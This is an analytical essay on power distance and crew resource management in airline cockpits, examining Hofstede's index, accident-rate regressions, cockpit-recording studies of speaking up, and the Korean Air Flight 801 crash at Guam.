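# Power distance, crew resource management and speaking up about safety, from airline cockpits to AI laboratories

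## What power distance and crew resource management are, and what surveys show

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. This fails when the junior pilot, the first officer, sees a danger but stays quiet or hints too gently instead of contradicting the captain. Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews in communication, leadership, cross-checking and error management, and airlines adopted it largely to deal with this problem. Power distance is the degree to which less powerful people in a group expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored whole countries on it, and aviation researchers used the scores to explain why pilots of some nationalities might find it harder than others to challenge a captain. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later popularized that explanation. CRM is now also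 a model for people who want staff at AI laboratories (the companies and institutes that develop the most capable AI models) to speak up about danger.

### Crew resource management

In 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 were so absorbed in a landing gear problem near Portland, Oregon, that they did not realise they were running out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed. In *Culture in the Cockpit*, a study of the cultural assumptions behind CRM, Cookson notes that this crash is often cited as the most important trigger for the training. He groups it with the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in the Florida Everglades in 1972 and the runway collision of a KLM and a Pan Am jet at Tenerife in 1977. In all three he finds overbearing captains and junior officers who were unable to voice their concerns. This does not quite fit the account of Flight 173, because officers who had not noticed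 the fuel shortage would have had no concern about it to voice. CRM courses came to teach both skills, noticing problems and speaking up about them.

The first CRM courses were an attempt to reduce pilot error, which NASA had found played a part in most air crashes. At a NASA workshop in 1979, the chairman, John Lauber, reviewed interviews with airline pilots, a simulator study of crews from an American airline, and 62 accidents and 250 incidents involving jet transports. Most of this research concerned American crews, as Cookson points out, and the training that grew out of it soon spread to airlines worldwide.

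A modern course usually covers communication, situation awareness (keeping an accurate picture of what is happening to the flight), decision-making, leadership and followership, stress management and critique. Junior officers practise asserting themselves politely, and captains learn to make this easier for them. The psychologist Robert Ginnett, drawing on NASA research with American crews, described how effective captains use the preflight briefing to show that they are competent, admit that they are not perfect, and involve the rest of the crew.

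Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues at the University of Texas, who did much of the research behind the training, give the most thorough account of how it changed. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, they concede that the link between the early curricula and pilot error was unclear and that many participants lost sight of the purpose. Their remedy was to centre the training on threats and errors. In their model, threats come from outside the crew, such as high terrain, a system malfunction or a wrong instruction from air traffic control, while errors are the crew's own. A crew can avoid some errors by recognising a threat early, as when pilots who expect bad weather at their destination load more fuel and reconsider their alternate airport. Once somebody has made an error, the crew has to detect it and respond, and an error that nobody catches may lead to another error or to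 an accident. A first officer who speaks up has a defined role in this model, because an error that only one pilot has detected still has to be corrected.

There is less evidence that the training prevents accidents than its reputation suggests. Cookson cites two extensive reviews, from 2001 and 2006, in which Eduardo Salas and colleagues could not determine whether CRM had any impact on the safety of organisations. Supporters of CRM point to particular flights, especially United Airlines Flight 232, which crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989 after losing its flight controls. The captain said afterwards that the crew would not have survived without CRM techniques. He was well placed to judge, but one flight is little evidence of the training's average effect.

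In the 1980s many people in the industry believed that any airline could use CRM with minor changes. The Texas group then saw it become less effective as airlines applied it "mindlessly", in their word, to non-Western pilots and to other groups such as flight attendants and maintenance staff. That experience led the group to research on national culture, including Hofstede's.

### How Hofstede built the index

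Hofstede got his data more or less by accident, while working as a psychologist on IBM's international staff from 1967 to 1971. The company surveyed virtually all its employees, from unskilled workers to research scientists, and surveyed them again between 1971 and 1973. Hofstede (1983), in *The Cultural Relativity of Organizational Practices and Theories*, put the total at over 116,000 questionnaires, with enough answers from 40 countries for systematic analysis. He published scores for those 40 countries in *Culture's Consequences* (1980) and later expanded the set to 50 countries and three multi-country regions.

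The Power Distance Index (PDI) is his country score for power distance. It combines the answers to three questions:

- how frequently, in the employees' experience, they were afraid to express disagreement with their managers;
- which of several described styles of decision-making came closest to that of their own boss;
- which of those styles they would prefer in a boss.

His formula is

**PDI = 135 − 25a + b − c**

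where *a* is the country's mean answer on fear, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom), *b* is the percentage of employees who see their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and *c* is the percentage who would prefer a consultative boss. The constant 135 merely shifts the results so that most countries land between 0 and 100.

Suppose employees in a country average 2.8 on fear, 55% call their boss autocratic or paternalistic, and 35% would like a consultative one. The country scores 135 − 70 + 55 − 35 = 85. If employees become less afraid, moving the average to 3.6, and nothing else changes, the score falls by 20 points to 65. The formula allows scores from −90 to 210, but actual scores run from about 11, for Austria, to 104, for Malaysia.

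Only one of the three terms concerns the fear of contradicting a superior, which is what matters in a cockpit. A country can score high because its employees report directive bosses or do not want to be consulted, even if they are no more afraid than employees elsewhere. The formula is also in some tension with Hofstede's theory. He held that national character shows in people's values, meaning what they desire, and not in their perceptions of what happens at work. Yet two of his three questions are about perceptions, so an employee who reports fear may just have a frightening manager.

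Hofstede ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of answers that vary together, with the 40 countries as his cases. Three factors accounted for half of the variance between countries. One of them combined power distance with individualism, the extent to which people look after themselves rather than a close-knit group, so he separated the two by theoretical reasoning. He had some grounds for doing so, since France and Belgium were individualist countries with fairly large power distance. But power distance was large in all of his collectivist countries.

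### What pilots answered

Helmreich and colleagues found that average attitudes to power distance differed widely among pilots from 22 national groups. They were testing a common view in aviation that the cockpit is free of national culture because pilots everywhere share one task. Their questionnaire took Hofstede's survey as its benchmark and added items about flying. Its measure of power distance, the Command Scale, uses statements about whether juniors should question superiors' decisions and whether leaders should consult or command. Pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil were the most accepting of unequal power. Irish, Danish and Norwegian pilots were the least accepting, and American pilots were also near the low end.

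Ashleigh Merritt, a member of the same group, made the closest comparison with Hofstede's own figures. In a 2000 article, she used answers from 9,400 pilots in 19 countries and found a correlation of .87 between the pilots' power distance scores and Hofstede's. Hofstede's IBM scores therefore account for roughly three quarters of the variance between the pilots' national averages (.87 squared is .76), which is a lot for people in another occupation surveyed some two decades later. However, the figure comes from an analysis in which Merritt replaced Hofstede's exact items with other questions. A researcher who can choose the questions has more chances of finding agreement than one who must use the original three, so the result supports a general ranking of countries better than it supports the PDI formula.

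The Texas group also studied pilots' professional culture, where answers were very similar across countries. All 19 national groups averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 for "I like my job". Pilots in many countries also said that emergencies do not impair their decisions and that a true professional leaves personal problems outside the cockpit. Helmreich and colleagues consider these beliefs unrealistic and hazardous, since a pilot who feels invulnerable sees little use in a colleague's warning. One pilot told a CRM seminar that checklists were "for the lame and weak".

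Organisational culture differed more. In the paper, a safety culture is something an organisation reaches through a strong commitment to gathering data on danger and acting on it in advance, to training, and to open communication between management and the people who do the work. At one airline 68% of pilots agreed that their safety suggestions would be acted on, and at another only 19% did. The gap was smaller when pilots were asked whether they knew the correct channels for raising a safety question, with 85% and 57% agreeing. Most pilots at the second airline therefore knew whom to tell, but few expected their suggestions to be acted on. The companies are identified only as Airline A and Airline B, and if they are from different countries, some of the gap may be due to national culture. Even so, management can give pilots reason to expect a response, and pilots who don't expect one may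 keep quiet whether or not they are deferential.

### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

In 2002 the British management scholar Brendan McSweeney published a long attack on the IBM study in the journal *Human Relations*. Hofstede (2002) replied in the same journal with the ironically titled *Dimensions do not exist*, which complained of an abrasive "diatribe" and defended his method point by point.

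McSweeney objected that employees of a single company cannot represent whole nations. Hofstede replied that he had measured differences between countries, which requires only equivalent samples, and that IBM's staff were unusually well matched across countries. He had also asked his questions of 362 managers from about 30 countries at a Swiss business school, none of them from IBM, and found the same major differences. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside measures, and he listed airline pilots among the groups with whom others had repeated the survey. He acknowledged, however, that "different replications confirm different dimensions".

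Later work has made the objection stronger than Hofstede allowed. Minkov and Kaasa (2020), in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, used work-related questions put to over 50,000 people in nationally representative samples from 47 countries. Two of Hofstede's other dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity, did not replicate, and Minkov and Kaasa call them artefacts of the IBM data. They did not report the same failure for power distance, but their result shows that a pattern inside one company can be mistaken for a pattern among nations.

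Some of the national samples were also small. Hofstede's later score for the Arabic-speaking countries rested on 79 respondents in the first survey round and 62 in the second, spread over seven countries. Hofstede said he had guarded against chance results by keeping only data that stayed stable across both rounds and by publishing the figures so that others could check them. Stability helps against random error, but it doesn't correct for a sample that is unrepresentative in the same way both times.

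McSweeney's deeper complaint was that Hofstede treated each national culture as uniform and as the cause of what people do. Hofstede granted that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but thought they were usually the only ones available and better than nothing. He denied having claimed that culture is the only thing that matters. He wrote that economic, political or institutional factors explain more in many practical cases, and that his correlations might reflect causes, effects or a hidden third factor. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board for new students, meaning that culture is a construct to keep only as long as it helps to predict behaviour. This position is reasonable and far more modest than many uses of his scores. On Hofstede's own terms, anyone who attributes a crash to the crew's national culture would first have to show that training, company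 policy or fatigue does not explain it better.

### Newer tests of the scores

Hofstede's power distance scores are still the ones in use. In *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025) compared the main sources of country scores and found that The Culture Factor, the consultancy formerly known as Hofstede Insights, replaced its individualism scores in 2023 but kept Hofstede's power distance scores. A power distance score quoted today is therefore based mostly on IBM employees' answers from around 1970, supplemented by later data and experts' estimates.

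Hofstede's power distance scores held up poorly in the largest recent re-test. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) put the power distance items from the latest version of his questionnaire, published in 2013, to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Across the 51 countries that Hofstede had scored, the old and new scores correlated at only .17. The item closest to the cockpit problem, which asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher, correlated with Hofstede's scores at .14. An item on whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses correlated much more strongly, at .54.

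Four fifths of these respondents were students, who may not know much about bosses. The scale itself is a more serious problem. Researchers commonly want a Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items on a scale rise and fall together, above .70. The power distance items scored −.71, so countries high on some items tended to be low on others. A scale this incoherent is poor evidence against the old scores. Gerlach and Eriksson also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which replications matched Hofstede's country differences relatively closely, though less so over time. Their own result does show that nobody can update the PDI with the instrument designed for the purpose.

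A smaller study gives Hofstede more support. Yi (2026), in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension*, surveyed 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Great Britain and New Zealand with a new 40-item questionnaire. The four countries still differed, but by less than the original rankings suggest. The claim that the gap has narrowed is hard to assess because rankings do not show the size of differences and the questions were new.

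Michael Minkov, who worked with Hofstede for years, doubts that power distance is a separate dimension. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), he analysed a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries and concluded that power distance looks like a facet of individualism and collectivism. Hofstede had separated power distance from individualism by theoretical reasoning. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that the revised individualism scores move East Asian countries to the middle of the scale or beyond it, close to the new score of the United States. If Minkov is right, much of the contrast drawn between East Asian and American cockpits loses its statistical basis.

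### From national averages to one cockpit

Even if the scores are sound, they describe whole countries, while a cockpit holds two or three people. Drawing conclusions about individuals or single organisations from country averages is known as the ecological fallacy. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) describes the classic demonstration from 1950, in which the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared illiteracy with foreign birth in the United States. The correlation was slightly positive among individuals, at .12, but −.53 among states. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they had settled in states where literacy was high, so the state averages alone would have suggested the opposite relationship.

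Hofstede gave the same warning in 1983. He wrote that the Japanese have, on average, a greater desire for strong authority than the English, but that some English people have a greater desire for it than quite a few Japanese. The overlap in his own data is large. McSweeney quotes his figure that nationality accounts for only 4.2% of the total variance in individual answers. With that share, if answers follow a normal curve, a person from a country one standard deviation above the average of all countries would give a higher answer than a person from a country one standard deviation below it about 62% of the time. If nationality made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

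Small differences of this kind may still matter over millions of flights, so it is fair to ask whether the PDI correlates with accident rates. But they cannot explain one crew's behavior. Robert Helmreich nevertheless used the scores to explain the crash of Avianca Flight 052 near New York in 1990. He suggested that the first officer and flight engineer were reluctant to propose alternatives to the captain because Colombia scores high on power distance. Cookson uses a remark from the cockpit to show how loose such readings can be. Shortly before the crash, one of the Colombian crew said that the air traffic controller was angry. Helmreich took this as a failure to concentrate on landing. On another theory of culture, in which some peoples put more weight on good relations while they work, the remark shows concern for the people involved, without neglect of the task. The remark fits both accounts,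 so it is not evidence for one over the other.

Even a perfect survey of the pilots on board would not be enough to predict how they would act, because what people say about authority can differ from what they do. McSweeney argues that no analysis of Hofstede's data can establish that culture drives behaviour, because the data contain no observations of behaviour. The pilot surveys have the same limit. A first officer who agrees that juniors should not question their captain may still call out when the fuel is low, and one who disagrees may freeze. If pilots in many countries misjudge how well they decide in an emergency, as the Texas results suggest, they may also misjudge how readily they would speak up in one.

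The Texas researchers found little systematic data on how crews handle threats and errors in normal operations, so they put observers on more than 300 flights at three airlines between July 1997 and November 1998. Crews faced at least one outside threat on 72% of the flights, and eleven on one flight. These threats included bad weather, mechanical faults and language problems with air traffic control.

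## Accident statistics and cockpit recordings

Researchers have used national accident figures and cockpit recordings to study whether deference to captains causes crashes, which questionnaires cannot show. The accident figures cover millions of flights but don't include what the crews said. Cockpit recordings do, but they come mostly from flights that crashed.

### Power distance and national accident figures

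In 1993, Boeing made the first well-known comparison between countries. According to *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017), it found that airline accident rates were high where power distance was high, and lower in individualist countries. Soeters and Boer (2000) found a similar pattern among the air forces of 14 NATO countries. Losses per 10,000 flying hours rose with power distance and fell with individualism, and the results were similar after they allowed for the share of mechanical failures. This comparison is fairer than Boeing's because air forces in one alliance are more alike than the world's airlines. But 14 countries is a small sample, and many military jets carry only one pilot, so first officers failing to speak up cannot fully explain the pattern.

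Critics objected that such correlations mean little without allowance for differences in airports, maintenance, air traffic control and weather. Enomoto and Geisler, two economists, tried to meet the objection. In their model, a first officer weighs the benefit of correcting the captain, which may be survival, against the discomfort of questioning a superior. They assumed that the benefit is the same everywhere and that the discomfort is greater where power distance is high. They then took the number of plane accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while the others stay fixed. Their equation, with rounded coefficients, is

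**accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × flights − 0.0006 × income + 2.98 × weather + 0.498 × PDI**

where income is average GDP per person in dollars, adjusted for prices, and weather is the precipitation, in inches, that falls in freezing months. Each million flights adds about five accidents. The PDI coefficient is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one for weather is not significant.

With a coefficient of 0.498, the equation predicts about 25 more accidents over the 43 years for a country with 50 more PDI points, whatever its traffic. A 50-point rise would more than double the total for the median country in the data, which had 23 accidents, but would add less than 2% to the United States' 1,335. If deference makes each flight slightly more dangerous, the number of extra accidents should grow with the number of flights. The equation also predicts about 70 accidents for Malaysia,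 which had 5, and a negative number for Qatar.

Enomoto and Geisler also ran the regression in standardised units so that the factors could be compared directly. A rise of one standard deviation in flights goes with a rise of 0.979 standard deviations in accidents, compared with 0.062 for PDI. Traffic was expected to dominate, especially as the United States accounts for about 45% of the flights in the data. The coefficient for PDI is nearly as large in size as the one for income, which is −0.073. Still, PDI adds very little to the fit. The equation explains 92.4% of the variance in accidents with PDI, and 92.1% when PDI is replaced by Hofstede's masculinity score, which has no significant effect.

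Individualism explains the variation as well as power distance does, accounting for 92.5% of it. Enomoto and Geisler entered the cultural scores one at a time because they overlap, so their results cannot show which of the two matters. This is a problem for the theory, which is specifically about deference to a superior, but it is consistent with Minkov's view that power distance is a facet of individualism and collectivism.

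### The countries behind the coefficient

Enomoto and Geisler published their full data, which makes it possible to check the result against individual countries. These are some of the entries:

| Country | PDI | Income per person | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | $16,100 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Philippines | 94 | $4,600 | 86 | 27.0 |
| Sudan | 80 | $2,500 | 51 | 135.4 |
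| Egypt | 80 | $8,100 | 27 | 17.4 |
| Tunisia | 80 | $8,000 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Qatar | 80 | $128,200 | 3 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 60 | $20,800 | 15 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | $44,800 | 1,335 | 4.47 |
| Canada | 39 | $35,700 | 323 | 13.8 |
| Costa Rica | 35 | $9,900 | 22 | 25.4 |

Malaysia has the highest PDI and one of the lowest accident rates, less than a fifth of the American rate. South Korea, the country at the centre of Gladwell's account, also has a lower rate than the United States over the whole period. These countries are exceptions, however, and accident rates do tend to be higher where PDI is higher. Of the 15 countries with a PDI of 40 or less, 13 had fewer than six accidents per million flights, compared with 7 of the 20 countries that score 80 or more.

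Wealth could easily explain this pattern. All but one of the 15 low-scoring countries had an average income above $24,000, and the exception, Costa Rica, had a high accident rate. The data therefore include almost no poor countries with low power distance to compare with those where it is high. The pattern disappears among countries with incomes above $20,000. The 14 with a PDI of 40 or less had a median of 4.0 accidents per million flights, and the ten with a PDI of 60 or more had a median of 3.1. This comparison is crude, and some of those countries had only two or three accidents, but it does not suggest that power distance makes flying more dangerous in rich countries.

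Hofstede gave the Arab countries a single regional score, so Enomoto and Geisler entered the same PDI of 80 for eleven countries, nearly a sixth of their sample. The accident rates of these countries range from 2.8 in Qatar to 135 in Sudan. PDI cannot explain any of that variation, nor can income explain why Egypt's rate is six times Tunisia's.

Some of the differences may come from how Enomoto and Geisler counted. Their accident count includes military transports and corporate jets, but their flight count includes only air carriers. A country with a busy air force and few airline flights will therefore look dangerous however well its airline pilots work together. The accident data may also have gaps. Italy has 8 accidents in 43 years, while Spain, with only about a quarter more flights, has 86.

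### The argument from infrastructure

Boeing paid for one of the main replies to this kind of research. In 2001 it gave a contract to Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studies how pilots work, and he wrote a white paper with Barbara Holder and an Aeromexico captain, Alejandro Pérez. *Culture and Flight Deck Operations* (Hutchins, Holder and Pérez, 2002) argues that a country's accident rate reflects its whole aviation infrastructure. Poor countries can afford less of this infrastructure, which in the paper includes regulation, airports, navigation and approach systems, weather forecasting, training, maintenance, and even the mail service that delivers pilots' charts.

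They illustrated the point with a deliberately silly predictor, daily calorie intake, which correlates at 0.97 with aviation safety across regions of the world. Calorie intake isn't a plausible cause of safer flying, but it is a sign of national wealth, which also pays for radar and runways. A correlation between a few regions can easily be high by chance, so the figure is a poor guide to the exact strength of the link. It does show that strong correlations with accident rates are easy to find, and PDI is another variable that tends to differ between rich and poor countries.

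Enomoto and Geisler included income to address this argument. They had figures on airport investment for only 24 countries and on airport maintenance for 15, so they used income as a proxy for both, and for education. But income correlated at only 0.19 with years of schooling, 0.14 with airport investment and 0.05 with maintenance, which is poor evidence that it can stand in for them. Income may track things they did not measure, such as the quality of regulators, but on these figures their equation hardly controls for infrastructure. Their weather control is also weak, because it gives the United States a value of zero and leaves out tropical storms.

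Helmreich and Merritt, whose pilot surveys drew on Hofstede's, had already rejected this use of accident figures in a 1998 book, arguing that national accident rates are not a valid way to rank the safety of pilots from different countries. Helmreich did use power distance to explain the Avianca crash, but his claim was about one crew, and he could at least point to what its members had said.

The physician Carlos Frederico Pinto (2026), in *The diagnosis of silence*, used Enomoto and Geisler's aviation result to argue that high-power-distance cultures endanger hospital patients by silencing warnings. But the regression behind that result includes no data on whether anyone stayed silent.

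### How often crews speak up before a crash

The largest study of what crews said is *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021). The researchers collected 372 transcripts from three online databases and kept 172 after removing duplicates, irretrievable files and transcripts that were not in English. The accidents took place between 1962 and 2018, involved airlines from 42 countries and killed 11,001 people. The researchers roughly estimate that this is 15% of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over the period.

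They measured two things. Safety voice means saying aloud that one perceives a hazard, to someone of equal or higher rank. Safety listening is how the hearer responds, by acting, agreeing, ignoring or rejecting. Research assistants went through the transcripts turn by turn, a turn being everything one person says before somebody else speaks. They marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, but not if the speaker was only reading a checklist. They then looked at the next three turns and scored the response:

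- 2 if somebody acted at once;
- 1 if somebody agreed;
- 0 if nobody responded;
- −1 if somebody disagreed or responded negatively.

The analysis covered 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. To check the coding, the researchers compared coders' judgements of safety voice on two transcripts, which contained 291 turns in total. Agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level the researchers call good. That score still leaves a fair amount of room for judgement, and two transcripts out of 172 is a small check.

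Someone spoke up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One of the two was Air India Flight 182, which a bomb destroyed in 1985, so its crew may have had no hazard to mention. On average, speakers mentioned a hazard in 14% of the turns in a transcript.

This is strong evidence against the idea that crews commonly crash in complete silence. Noort and colleagues had data only from crashes, but this limitation helps show that complete silence is also rare on endangered flights in general. If silence makes a crash more likely, silent crews should be more common among crashes than among all endangered flights, and they were nearly absent even from the crashes.

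However, Noort and colleagues counted a crew as speaking up if anyone in it made a single remark about a hazard, including the captain, whose silence was never the issue. Their coding also did not distinguish hints from demands. Before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer said of the altimeter, "I hate the altitude jumping around," and the captain did not respond. Noort and colleagues count this as safety voice, but it is also a good example of the softened speech that Gladwell blamed for crashes. He mainly argued that junior pilots hint when they should insist, so a finding that they nearly always say something does not contradict him.

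### What power distance predicted in the recordings

Power distance showed no linear relationship with the overall likelihood that a turn raised a danger. But with each additional PDI point, the odds that a junior crew member's turn raised a danger fell by 0.8%, while the odds for a captain's turn rose by 0.6%. Over 50 points, the junior's odds fall by about a third, so if 14 of every 100 turns by a first officer raised a danger on a low-PDI airline, about 10 would on an airline 50 points higher.

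This is the most direct evidence that power distance affects speech in the cockpit, and it concerns the people the theory is about. The effect is moderate, and the evidence for it is not especially firm, because the researchers ran many tests and the p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, were between .03 and .04. Captains' greater share of the warnings may also arise because high-PDI captains give their juniors less chance to speak, or because these captains notice the hazard first and say so.

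Noort and colleagues found that PDI was unrelated to how well others listened when juniors spoke up, with a correlation of −.04. They had expected power distance to work partly through listening, with captains in high-PDI cockpits dismissing their juniors, who would then give up. The average response across all accidents was 0.89, close to agreement, and in 82 accidents every response was favourable. But in 33 accidents people listened poorly repeatedly, in one case 33 times.

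Poor listening has causes other than rank. On Kalitta Flight 808, which stalled and crashed in 1993, the flight engineer twice warned about low airspeed, the second time telling the pilots to "keep your airspeed up". The captain was trying to find a strobe light that marked the approach and kept asking where it was. He may have been too focused on the light to take in a warning from anybody. A first officer's willingness to speak would not solve that problem, although a more forceful warning might.

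The recordings also don't establish whether power distance affects safety. Noort and colleagues found that accident investigators more often blamed crew interaction for accidents at airlines from high-PDI countries. But investigators may know the theory and look harder for deference in crews from countries with a reputation for it.

Their measure of power distance is indirect as well. They could not find out the pilots' nationalities, so they used the PDI of the country where the airline was registered. Airlines hire foreign pilots, and even local pilots may not match their country's score, so applying it to them risks the ecological fallacy. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so, as they point out, the real effect could be larger than they found. Translation could bias the result in either direction, because a translator may make a polite warning sound vaguer or more direct than it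 was.

### Changes since the introduction of CRM

If CRM works as intended, crews should speak up more and captains should listen better. Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981, roughly when the training began. Listening improved, but safety voice declined, which they had not expected. They report that the improvement in listening appeared on low-PDI airlines. Their account of safety voice is inconsistent. They limit the change to low-PDI settings in the abstract, describe the decline as "especially strong" there in the results, and write in the conclusion that voice improved.

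They suggest that captains who respond to the first warning do not need a second, so better listening could reduce the number of warnings. Alternatively, crews who speak up effectively may now avoid the accident and so never enter the data. Suppose that 100 crews face a danger, that 80 give a clear warning, and that a clear warning prevents nine crashes in ten. Eight of those 80 crews still crash. If the other 20 all crash too, only 8 of the 28 crashed crews gave a clear warning, although 80 of the 100 crews in danger did. As clear warnings become more effective, a smaller share of crashed crews will have given one.

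Longer recordings could also explain some of the decline. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) notes that recorders from the 1960s onward typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s onward keep 120. A longer recording contains more ordinary conversation from before anything went wrong, so the share of turns that mention a danger will fall even if crews give just as many warnings. This would not explain any decline that took place before the longer recorders came in.

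The evidence that listening improved is also weaker than it looks. Noort and colleagues report F(1, 133) = 1.685 with a p-value below .001, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about .20, which is not significant. One of the reported figures must be wrong, and their finding that crews listened to juniors less than to captains has the same kind of mismatch. Even if listening did improve, CRM may not be the cause, because airlines adopted it at different times and cockpits changed in other ways after 1981. For example, flight engineers disappeared, which changed who was there to speak and listen.

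### Studies of near misses

The best way to get past these limits is to include flights that did not crash. Pandolfo and colleagues studied 45 incidents: 15 with deaths, 15 with damage to an aircraft but no deaths, and 15 with neither. They took some incidents from the same set of transcripts and others from recordings of air traffic control radio. They examined how listeners responded to 172 warnings and requests, but they could not compare speaking up with staying silent because they chose only incidents in which somebody spoke up.

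They concluded that good listening means engaging with a concern, whether or not the listener agrees with it. A good listener can act on a warning, decline it for a reason, ask what the speaker means, or help work out the problem. Poor listeners openly dismiss the warning, which was rare, or only appear to consider it. This definition improves on the earlier scale, which runs from rejection to action, because warnings are sometimes wrong. When a take-off alarm sounded on United Flight 9963 in 1968, the captain suggested that the trim setting was at fault, and the first officer correctly told him that it was not, a response that would score −1 on the earlier scale.

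Agreement can be just as misleading. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada Flight 759, approaching San Francisco at night, asked about lights they could see on their runway. The controller told them that nobody else was on it, and they accepted his answer. He was right about the runway, but they were lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, so his prompt and polite reply to this first warning left everyone mistaken. A pilot on one of the waiting aircraft saw what was happening and said so bluntly over the radio, and the controller ordered Flight 759 to abort the landing. That pilot was outside the crew and had no captain to defer to.

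In her doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) tested the idea on 412 incidents. She found that when crews had lost track of their situation, good listening helped them recover it, which in turn reduced the severity of the outcome. To code the responses, she used a method described in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*. Coders using that method agreed closely in a test on 150 incidents, a much better check than the two transcripts Noort and colleagues used. However, emergencies that leave a crew more time to listen may also be easier to survive, which could by itself produce a correlation between listening and outcome.

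In *Present but Useless*, Guo and Yang (2026) return to power and culture to explain why some spoken warnings change nothing, a problem they call "structural silence". The cockpit exchanges they present are compressed, and some appear to be reconstructed, so they are poor evidence on a question that depends on exact wording. *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, a 2022 study, is more useful for training. It found that crew members felt safer speaking up with captains who invited feedback, used inclusive language and admitted that they could be wrong. An airline can teach captains to do these things whatever its country's PDI.

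## Korean Air: one crash, its explanations and the airline's reform

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. In *Outliers* (2008), Malcolm Gladwell used the crash as a leading example of how deference to rank can bring down an airliner. Readers can check his account against the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), which records what the crew said and what the aircraft was doing at the time.

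### The approach to Guam

The captain, aged 42, was flying. The first officer, 40, worked the radio and was supposed to monitor him, and the flight engineer, 57, read the checklists. In cloud, airliners usually land by following two radio beams, a localizer that keeps them in line with the runway and a glideslope that brings them down at the right angle. Guam's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, comparing their altitude with their distance from a radio beacon 3.3 nautical miles before the runway. According to the chart, they had to stay at 2,000 feet until they were 1.6 miles from the beacon, then at 1,440 feet until they had passed it. After that, they could descend to 560 feet.

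Half an hour before the crash, the captain briefed the other two. He mentioned that the glideslope was out and the minimum altitude was 560 feet, but he expected to see the runway and did not go through the steps. Ten minutes later he complained about the airline's schedules and said he was sleepy. The first officer said, "Captain, Guam condition is no good," and the crew spent several minutes steering around rain clouds.

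About two and a half minutes before the crash, the controller cleared the crew for the approach and said the glideslope was unusable. The first officer acknowledged the clearance but not the warning. The flight engineer asked whether the glideslope was working, and the captain said it was. A speaker the investigators could not identify asked why it was working, and the first officer said, "not useable". The captain soon seemed to accept this, saying the glideslope was not good and asking for 1,440 feet on the altitude selector. But he went below 2,000 feet while still 3.5 miles from the beacon, about two miles too early, and nobody objected.

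Fifty-three seconds before impact, the captain had the first officer set 560 feet, and the aircraft descended through 1,440 feet well before the beacon. The captain asked again whether the glideslope was working, and nobody answered. When an automatic voice announced that they were 500 feet above the ground, the flight engineer said "eh?" in astonishment, then went on with the checklist. Twelve seconds before impact, the system announced "minimums", then warned that they were descending too fast. The first officer replied, "sink rate okay".

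Six seconds before impact, the first officer said, "let's make a missed approach", meaning they should climb away and try again. He repeated the call, and the flight engineer said "go around". The captain agreed and added power, but he raised the nose too slowly. The aircraft hit the hill at about 660 feet, 100 feet above the altitude he had set.

### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the failure of the other two men to monitor and cross-check him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. At a hearing in March 1998, Korean Air conceded that the crew had apparently ignored several important procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Korean Air Admits Crew Made Mistakes in Guam Crash*.

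It was after midnight in Seoul, past the captain's usual bedtime, and he had been awake for 11 hours since a nap. His training had also prepared him badly. Korean Air's simulator sessions followed a fixed script, and the only step-down approach that pilots practised more than once was at Seoul's Kimpo Airport, where the distance equipment is at the airport. At Guam it was at the beacon in the hills. A pilot who confused the two would think he was over three miles closer to the runway than he was. The investigators thought the captain may have made this mistake, and that the other two may have made it too.

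The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control at Guam, had a radar system that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, but had disabled it for almost the whole area in February 1995 because of nuisance alarms. A working system would have sounded an alarm 64 seconds before the crash, which investigators thought was long enough for controllers to alert the crew. The approach controller should also have been watching the flight on radar but was not.

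None of the report's 36 findings mentions Korean culture. The investigators did consider deference, but they could not tell why the first officer and flight engineer had not challenged the captain earlier. The captain's briefing may have prepared them poorly, or they may have missed his errors or been unwilling to confront him. The first officer was probably also using an outdated chart with different altitudes.

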